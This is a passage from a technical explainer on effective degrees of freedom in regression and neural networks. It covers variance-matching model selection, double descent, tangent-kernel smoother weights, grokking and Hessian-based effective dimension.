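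### Matching the variance

Allerbo and Schön start from the observation that a good fit's predictions at new inputs are distributed roughly like the training outputs. A curve that collapses to zero varies too little, and one that swings varies too much. Their rule, matching of sample variances, centres the outputs and selects the setting that minimises

|average of y_i² − average of f̂(x)² over new inputs|

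The new inputs need no outputs. In the experiments they came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training inputs.

To do without the training outputs as well, Allerbo and Schön average over random ones, the step that made generalised cross-validation fail. This leaves the trace form of the rule:

|1 − E‖s(x)‖²|

The expectation is Curth and colleagues' generalised number divided by n, so the rule selects the fit whose generalised number is closest to n.

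A linear smoother's variance at new inputs is σ²E‖s(x)‖², so minimising the trace form is the same as making that variance as close as possible to the noise variance σ². The rule does not estimate σ², because σ² is a factor of both variances and cancels. The selected setting is therefore the same for clean and noisy data.

The target is also odd, because a perfect predictor would have no variance, and the mean square of its predictions would be σ² lower than that of the outputs. Allerbo and Schön defend the target as a compromise, because estimating the bias requires outputs, and a variance that is far too low usually comes with a large bias.

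For ridge regression they work out how much the compromise costs. Let n and p grow with p/n approaching γ, let the features have unit variance, and write the penalty as nλ. The rule then selects

λ = 3√(γ/2) − γ − 1

when γ is between ½ and 2, and λ = 0 otherwise. The best value is γ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, the sum of the squared true coefficients over σ². For ratios from 1 to 80, the rule's excess error is less than 2.45 times the lowest possible, whatever the value of γ.

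Outside that range the guarantee fails, and the rule can regularise too little or too much. With twice as many features as points and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, it selects λ = 0, and the limiting formulas give an excess error 11 times the lowest. With equal numbers of features and points and a ratio of 1,000, it regularises too much, and the excess error is 5.5 times the lowest. Rescaling the target would help, but choosing the scale requires estimating the signal-to-noise ratio, which requires the outputs.

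### Test results without outputs

Allerbo and Schön tested variance matching in the same experiments as output-free generalised cross-validation. They used a stricter version of the trace form that compares every entry of the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ with the matching entry of I/n. The results are median accuracy for the two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and median R² for the other datasets. The baseline was ten-fold cross-validation, except for the networks, where it was early stopping on held-out data.

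| Data | Model | With outputs | Variance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel production | Linear ridge | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Superconductors | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| CPU run time | Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| City power use | Kernel ridge | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CPU run time | Kernel ridge | 0.91 | 0.65 |

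Most rows are close, even though the rule doesn't use the outputs. The networks were also trained on random outputs, and the real outputs were used only to set the weights on the networks. But kernel ridge regression on CPU run time lost a quarter of the explained variance, and half of its ten results fell outside the range from 0.51 to 0.76. The analyst varied the bandwidth in that experiment, and the inputs alone don't show how quickly run time changes with them.

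Random forests did much worse. On MNIST, a forest that grew its trees on random outputs scored 0.29, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary forest. On CPU run time, the scores were 0.34 and 0.96. These forests used default settings, so their results are evidence against growing trees without outputs, not against variance matching. Allerbo and Schön attribute the gap to how trees use the outputs to choose splits. They do not recommend leaving out the outputs in practice.

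The trace form has a more basic weakness, which appears in nearest-neighbour regression. With one neighbour, the weight vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so ‖s(x)‖² = 1 at every input and the trace form is exactly zero, the lowest score any fit can have. With k neighbours the score is 1 − 1/k, so the trace form selects k = 1 on every data set. It does so even with 100 points and a constant f, where averaging all the outputs would cut the excess error by a factor of 100.

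The stricter version is also zero at k = 1 if each training point is the nearest neighbour of an equal share of new inputs. On the real data, the search started at k = 2, so the good nearest-neighbour results do not show which k the rule would have chosen if k = 1 had been included.

The trace form gives the four interpolating fits on the circle scores of 0 for nearest neighbour, 0.08 for ℓ = 0.16, 0.33 for straight lines and 0.91 for ℓ = 0.01. It gives the worst score to the collapsed curve (ℓ = 0.01), which the new-input effective numbers would have selected, but among the other three it gives better scores to fits with more average noise.

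### What the criteria need

The criteria differ in the information that they add to df.

| Criterion | Training outputs | Noise variance | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and generalised CV | Yes | No | No |
| Marginal likelihood | Yes | Yes, or estimated with the bandwidth | No |
| Derivative control | No | No | No |
| Variance matching | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variance matching, trace form | No | No | Yes |

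Only cross-validation estimates prediction error directly, and it should be the default for most purposes. Derivative control and the trace form ignore the outputs, so they make sense when outputs are very scarce, or as a starting point for a search that uses outputs.

All five criteria are less reliable when new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Cross-validation estimates the error at inputs like the training inputs, and the theorems on its accuracy assume that new points come from the same distribution. If the analyst knows how much more or less common each kind of input will be in future, weighting the held-out errors by that ratio corrects the estimate, provided the training data contain some inputs of every kind.

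No weighting helps when future inputs lie beyond the edge of the data. Suppose both training outputs are 1 and all future inputs lie one spacing past the second point. The wide kernel predicts 0.82 there and the narrow one predicts almost zero. The wide kernel is much better if f is still 1 there, and the narrow one is much better if f has fallen to 0. In both cases, the leave-one-out score is 0.01 for the wide kernel and 1.00 for the narrow one. The trace form can use the new location, where it gives 2.31 for the wide kernel and 1.00 for the narrow one, but these values don't depend on f either.

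## Double descent and neural networks

As an analyst adds parameters to a model, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the point where the model first has enough parameters to interpolate the training data. The fits in the second descent all pass through every training point, so they have the same effective number of parameters, df = n.

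Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors named double descent in 2019, though others had seen it in neural networks in the 1990s. Belkin's group found it in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. They argued that the U-shaped curve in statistics textbooks, where test error is lowest at medium complexity, describes only models too small to fit the training data exactly.

### A peak only at new inputs

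Curth gives a regression example with 100 training points and noise with a standard deviation of ½. The true function is the sum of 50 features divided by √50, and any further features are irrelevant. The analyst fits the first p features by least squares, using the minimum-norm fit once p exceeds 100. The expected errors below assume that the features are independent and standard normal.

| Features p | df | Fixed-input error | New-input error |
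|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.48 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

The expected error on new inputs is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features. It falls to 1.00 at about 200 features, then slowly rises because the minimum-norm fit captures a shrinking share of the signal.

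The fixed-input error does not fall a second time. It stays at 2σ² = 0.5 from 100 features onwards, because every interpolating fit has this error. On a plot of new-input error against df, all fits with 100 or more features would lie on the vertical line df = 100, at heights from 1.00 to infinity.

Belkin's group suggested that statisticians had missed double descent because they rarely used unregularised models with more parameters than data points. Curth considers it at least as important that much of the classical theory assumed fixed inputs, for which the error cannot fall a second time.

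The textbook trade-off between bias and variance can fail at new inputs even for small, simple models. Curth fitted k-nearest-neighbour models to 100 points with five features and a curved true function. At the training inputs, increasing k raised bias and lowered variance. At new inputs, bias was lowest at an intermediate k, and increasing k from 1 to 10 lowered both.

A new input usually has no exact match in the training data, so averaging neighbours can predict better than copying the nearest one. Suppose f(x) = x, the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the new input is 0.4. Ignoring noise, the nearest neighbour predicts 0, an error of 0.4, while the average of both neighbours predicts 0.5, an error of 0.1.

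### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues repeated Belkin's experiments with trees, boosting and regression on 10,000 MNIST images. They concluded that each double descent curve joins two ordinary curves.

In the tree experiment, Curth and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. A tree cannot have more leaves than training points, so once it was fully grown, they added parameters by averaging more trees. When they varied leaves and trees separately, test error had at most one fall and one rise as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, and it fell and levelled off as they added trees with the number of leaves per tree fixed. The second descent appeared only when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

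The boosting experiment has a similar switch. It first adds boosting rounds until the training error is almost zero, then averages several independently boosted models. Here too, neither change alone produced double descent.

The regression experiment is harder to separate because the analyst only adds random features throughout. But Curth and colleagues prove that a minimum-norm fit to more than n features is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of them, which are the directions in which the training inputs vary. Adding features beyond the n-th therefore changes these directions but leaves the number of fitted coefficients at n.

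They then varied the number of directions used and the number of excess features separately. Error was U-shaped in the number of directions and fell as the number of excess features grew. By alternating between the two, they produced curves with several peaks, including peaks at p > n. They also produced second descents in models that never interpolate.

The argument is convincing for trees and boosting, where the procedure visibly changes at the peak. For regression it is more a matter of interpretation. Minimum-norm least squares is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero, for any number of features, so an analyst can use one rule throughout and still see the peak. Regularisation does remove most of the peak, as in Shinkyu's ridge simulations.

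### Equal scores on both sides of the peak

Curth and colleagues also plotted test error against their generalised effective number of parameters, which is n times the average sum of squared weights at the test inputs. In all three experiments, this number stopped rising where the method of adding parameters changed. In the regression experiment, it then fell, while the same quantity computed at the training inputs stayed at n. Test error followed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the test-input number, without a separate second descent.

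The 100-point example shows the effect of the folding. The table adds the generalised effective number of parameters and the intrinsic score of Patil and colleagues, which is the number of features at which ordinary least squares would be as prone to overfit pure noise as the model is.

| Features p | New-input error | Generalised number | Intrinsic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 25 | 20 |
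| 50 | 0.51 | 102 | 50 |
| 90 | 2.75 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 110 | 3.12 | 1,111 | 90.9 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 101 | 58.2 |
| 300 | 1.04 | 50 | 49.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 11 | 40.9 |

When the errors are plotted against the generalised number, they form two U-shaped curves, one for models with fewer than 100 features and one for models with more. The peak moves to the far right of both, but the curves do not coincide. The models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same generalised number, yet the larger one has twice the error because it misses half of the signal. The plots by Curth and colleagues show the opposite pattern, where models with more trees or more excess features tended to have lower error at a given score.

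Patil and colleagues find a similar fold in their simulation with up to 300 features. The intrinsic score falls once there are more features than training points, so every overparameterised fit has an equivalent smaller model. The true function is nonlinear in the features, and adding features helps a linear model approximate it. The best predictor has more than 100 features but a fairly low score.

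The equivalence concerns optimism on pure noise, so it does not imply equal accuracy. In the table, the fit with 300 features has almost the same intrinsic score as least squares with 50 features, but twice the error. The emergent score, which includes bias, is 50 for the 50-feature model and 76.5 for the 300-feature model.

The equivalent model also has a minimum size. An interpolating linear smoother has zero training error even on pure noise, but its test error is at least σ². With 100 training points, its intrinsic score is therefore at least 37.9, however smooth the fit is between the points.

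### Flexibility and sensitivity to noise

Allerbo and Schön object that double descent can never appear on these plots, because the scores are implicitly defined through the generalisation error. The table partly supports them, since large squared weights cause both the peak in the error and the high score, so the peak is always at the right-hand edge. But the models with 50 and 200 features show that the score does not determine the error.

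Their own plots use feature-similarity complexity, which measures what a model could fit, based on how similar its features are at different inputs. They repeated Belkin's experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Method | Data | How the model grows | Second descent against feature-similarity complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | MNIST | More features | Yes |
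| Random forest | MNIST | More leaves, then more trees | Yes |
| Neural network | MNIST | More hidden units | No |
| Neural network | CIFAR-10 | More hidden units | No |
| Boosted trees | CIFAR-10 | Deeper trees | No |

The two groups therefore disagree about random features and forests. For forests, a theorem by Allerbo and Schön shows why. It covers averages of B models whose kernels give every input the same similarity to itself. The complexity of the average exceeds that of a single model by

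(1 − 1/B) × (1 − ρ) × V

where ρ is now the correlation between the individual models' kernels and V is the variance of the similarities within one kernel. Twenty trees give 95 per cent of the largest possible increase. Averaging trees makes the forest more flexible, but it also spreads each prediction over more training outputs, which lowers the generalised number. Both groups can be right about forests because one measures flexibility and the other measures sensitivity to noise.

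In the original MNIST experiment, Belkin's group started each small network from the trained parameters of a slightly smaller one, but started the overparameterised networks from random values. When the experiment was repeated, the second descent began exactly where the initialisation changed, and the randomly initialised networks had lower feature-similarity complexity. Allerbo and Schön conclude that double descent in this case may be an artefact of that change.

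That explanation does not cover the CIFAR-10 results, for which they initialised every network in the same way. Test error still showed double descent as they added hidden units. The double descent disappeared on the new axis because complexity eventually fell as the networks grew. They suggest that large networks adapt to the data more easily and don't need to become as complex.

The result depends partly on how complexity was averaged over training. A network's features change as it learns, so the complexity at each step was weighted by how much the training loss fell at that step. If 90 per cent of the fall happened at a complexity of 0.3 and the rest at 0.8, the network's average complexity would be 0.35. Complexity usually rises during training, so this average gives little weight to the most complex stage. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer, and were trained on only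 1,000 images, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels.

### A kernel that narrows during training

In kernel regression, Allerbo produced a second descent by changing the features during training. The method, a form of gradient descent, starts from a prediction of zero everywhere and repeatedly adds a small correction:

new prediction at x = old prediction at x + η × k(x)·(y − current fitted values)

Here η is a small step size. The kernel starts wide and becomes narrower whenever the training fit improves too slowly. The analyst sets a minimum bandwidth, and a smaller minimum allows a more complex model.

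On Allerbo's 20 noisy sine points, a minimum bandwidth of 0.5 gave a good fit, while minimum bandwidths of 1 and 0.1 failed in the same way as constant bandwidths. Lowering the minimum to 0.01 gave a good fit again, whereas a constant bandwidth of 0.01 gives a curve near zero between the points.

With two training points whose outputs are both 1, the prediction at their midpoint depends on which kernel is fitted first. If a wide kernel (ρ = 0.9) goes first with λ = 0.44, it gives fitted values of 0.81 and a midpoint prediction of 0.83. A narrow kernel (ρ = 0.0001) then interpolates the remaining 0.19 at each point but adds only 0.04 at the midpoint, which brings the prediction there to 0.87. If the narrow kernel goes first, it interpolates both outputs, leaves nothing for the wide kernel to fit and predicts 0.20 at the midpoint. Both orders give S = I and df = 2.

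Allerbo derives an error bound that explains the pattern in similar terms. Training with a wide kernel adds little error between the training points, and training with a very narrow one also adds little if the remaining residuals are small. At intermediate bandwidths, the kernel can behave very differently at new inputs than at training inputs. A minimum bandwidth of 0.1 keeps the method in this range too long.

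The method also performed well on real data. Allerbo split four data sets into samples with about 80 training points each and compared the narrowing kernel with two ways of choosing a constant bandwidth and λ. The table gives the median R² on test data.

| Data | Narrowing kernel | Cross-validation | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU run time | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| City power use | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
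| Superconductors | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| UK temperature | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

These results use a threshold of 0.1 for deciding when the fit is improving too slowly. With a threshold of 0.5, the median was below that of cross-validation on all four data sets. The method therefore requires choosing a threshold instead of a bandwidth and λ, although one threshold value worked well throughout.

### What is exact for neural networks

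A neural network is generally not a linear smoother, because training changes its features in ways that depend on the outputs. The proof that df = n for interpolating fits still applies if the network reaches zero squared training error for every draw of the noise.

In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training a fully connected network by gradient descent is exactly equivalent to kernel gradient descent in the limit of infinite width. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the predictions for two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. It depends on the network's initial parameters and stays constant during training.

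With squared loss, a constant kernel and initial predictions of zero, the fitted values after training time t are (I − exp(−tK))y. The network is then a linear smoother, and

df = (1 − exp(−tμ_1)) + … + (1 − exp(−tμ_n))

For eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, stopping training at t = 5 gives df = 1.00 + 0.63 = 1.63. Training time acts like 1/λ in ridge regression, so different combinations of kernel and training time can have the same df. If the kernel matrix K is invertible, df approaches n as training continues, regardless of what the model predicts between the training points.

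The kernel of a network of practical size changes during training, so these formulas no longer apply exactly. Allerbo's experiments suggest that this matters, because they show that the way the kernel changes can determine how an interpolating fit behaves at new inputs.

### A trained network as a sum of small steps

In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) compute approximate smoother weights for ordinary networks by adding up the changes that each training step makes to each prediction.

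1. A small training step changes the prediction at x by approximately the gradient of that prediction (its sensitivity to each parameter) times the change in the parameters.

2. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, this change is a weighted sum of the current residuals:

   change at x = γ × Σ κ_t(x, x_i) × (y_i − f_(t−1)(x_i))

Here γ is the learning rate, the sum runs over the training points used in the step, and κ_t is the tangent kernel at step t, divided by the number of those points.

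3. Suppose that every earlier prediction has the form s(x)·y + c(x), where c(x) comes from the network's initial predictions. Putting this into the formula gives a new prediction of the same form. The initial network has s(x) = 0, so the form holds at every later step.

This gives a weight vector s(x) for each input, from which Jeffares and colleagues calculate the generalised effective number of parameters. They tested the approximation on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 3 and 5. For small learning rates, the error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single linear approximation around the initial parameters. The method requires the gradient at every training and test input at every training step, and they expect it to be computationally impractical for extremely large networks.

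A network's weights, like a tree's, depend on the training outputs, so they do not give the exact variance of a prediction. Zero training error on one set of outputs also does not imply S = I, because the network could have learned features that suit only those outputs.

The same step-by-step form describes boosted trees, which differ from a network only in the kernel. A tree's kernel averages the training points in one leaf, so its squared weights add up to at most 1 at any input. A network's tangent kernel has no such limit. When Jeffares and colleagues increased the share of unusual inputs in the test set of a house-price data set, the network's kernel values grew relative to those at the training inputs, and its error increased faster than that of the boosted trees.

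### Networks with equal training error

Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. The generalised effective number of parameters kept rising with width at the training inputs, but at the test inputs it fell once the networks could interpolate. Among networks with training error near zero, the wider ones thus averaged over more training outputs when predicting new images.

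A single network can also have the same training error but very different test error at different points in training. In what is called grokking, test performance improves long after training performance has become perfect. Jeffares and colleagues reproduced two known examples, a polynomial regression task and MNIST classification by a network with unusually large initial parameters.

Earlier explanations of the two examples conflicted. One group had attributed grokking on MNIST to weight decay, which shrinks the parameters late in training, while another had shown that grokking can also occur as the parameters grow. In both of the repeated experiments, performance improved late in training as the gap widened between the generalised effective number of parameters at the training inputs and at the test inputs. With a standard initialisation, the MNIST network generalised after about 100 steps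 instead of 100,000 and had a much lower generalised effective number of parameters.

On MNIST, "perfect" training performance means that the network classifies every training image correctly. Its squared training error can still be positive and keep falling, so df may change too. Jeffares and colleagues lowered the learning rate in this experiment to keep their approximation accurate, which delayed perfect training performance and made the grokking less extreme.

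In a further comparison on the sine data, Allerbo trained networks of increasing size until they explained 99.9 per cent of the training variance or reached ten million passes through the data. The largest network generalised better than the next largest. Changing the training algorithm so that the tangent kernel behaved like a narrowing kernel improved the predictions further and took fewer iterations. Allerbo describes these results as preliminary.

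These experiments all measure an association. Width, initialisation and training time affect both the test error and the weights, and no experiment changed the generalised number while holding everything else constant. The generalised number also leaves out bias, so two networks with the same number could differ in accuracy.

### Classification and curvature

Most classification networks minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The step-by-step weights do not carry over directly to this loss. For two classes, each residual is the label minus a predicted probability, which is a nonlinear function of the network's output, so substituting one step into the next no longer gives a weighted sum of the labels. The network also cannot fit the labels exactly at finite parameter values, because its predicted probabilities never reach 0 or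 1.

Researchers can still measure how strongly a network's predictions depend on its training labels. Gao and Jojic (2016) extended Efron's approach to classification by perturbing the training data in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that the degrees of freedom did not simply equal the number of parameters, even for a tiny network that learns the exclusive-or function.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, estimate a network's generalised degrees of freedom, a measure that Jianming Ye introduced in 1998, for outcomes of 0 or 1. Their procedure flips a few randomly chosen labels, retrains the network and repeats this until it has flipped every label once. After many such rounds, it regresses each point's fitted probability on that point's label and adds up the slopes to get the estimate. A network that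 reproduced every label exactly, flipped or not, would have a slope of 1 at each point, and so n generalised degrees of freedom for n points.

In one set of simulations, Zhou and Landsittel trained networks with three inputs and five hidden units, or 26 parameters, on 200 observations. Flipping ten labels at a time, as they did, means that 100 rounds require 2,000 training runs. They compared the resulting estimate of the effective number of parameters with another, the gap between the log-likelihood on the training data and in cross-validation. The two estimates agreed only when the fitted model described the data well. Otherwise the cross-validation estimate was less stable. The networks were far too small to interpolate the training data, so the simulations provide no evidence about the second descent.

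Another approach uses the curvature of the training loss. Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2020) applied it to neural networks, building on work by David MacKay in 1991. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. If its eigenvalues are h_1, h_2, …, the effective dimension is

h_1/(h_1 + α) + h_2/(h_2 + α) + …

where α is a positive constant. Directions with high curvature, which the data determine well, count almost fully, and flat directions hardly count.

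Curth and colleagues object that the effective dimension cannot explain double descent in linear regression. For half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian is XᵀX, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K = XXᵀ. The effective dimension is therefore the df of ridge regression with λ = α. Adding a feature never lowers an eigenvalue of K, so the effective dimension never falls as p grows, even where the test error falls. In a neural network, extra units can change the curvature in either direction, so the effective dimension may fall as the network grows. But the regression case shows that a second descent can occur without such a fall.
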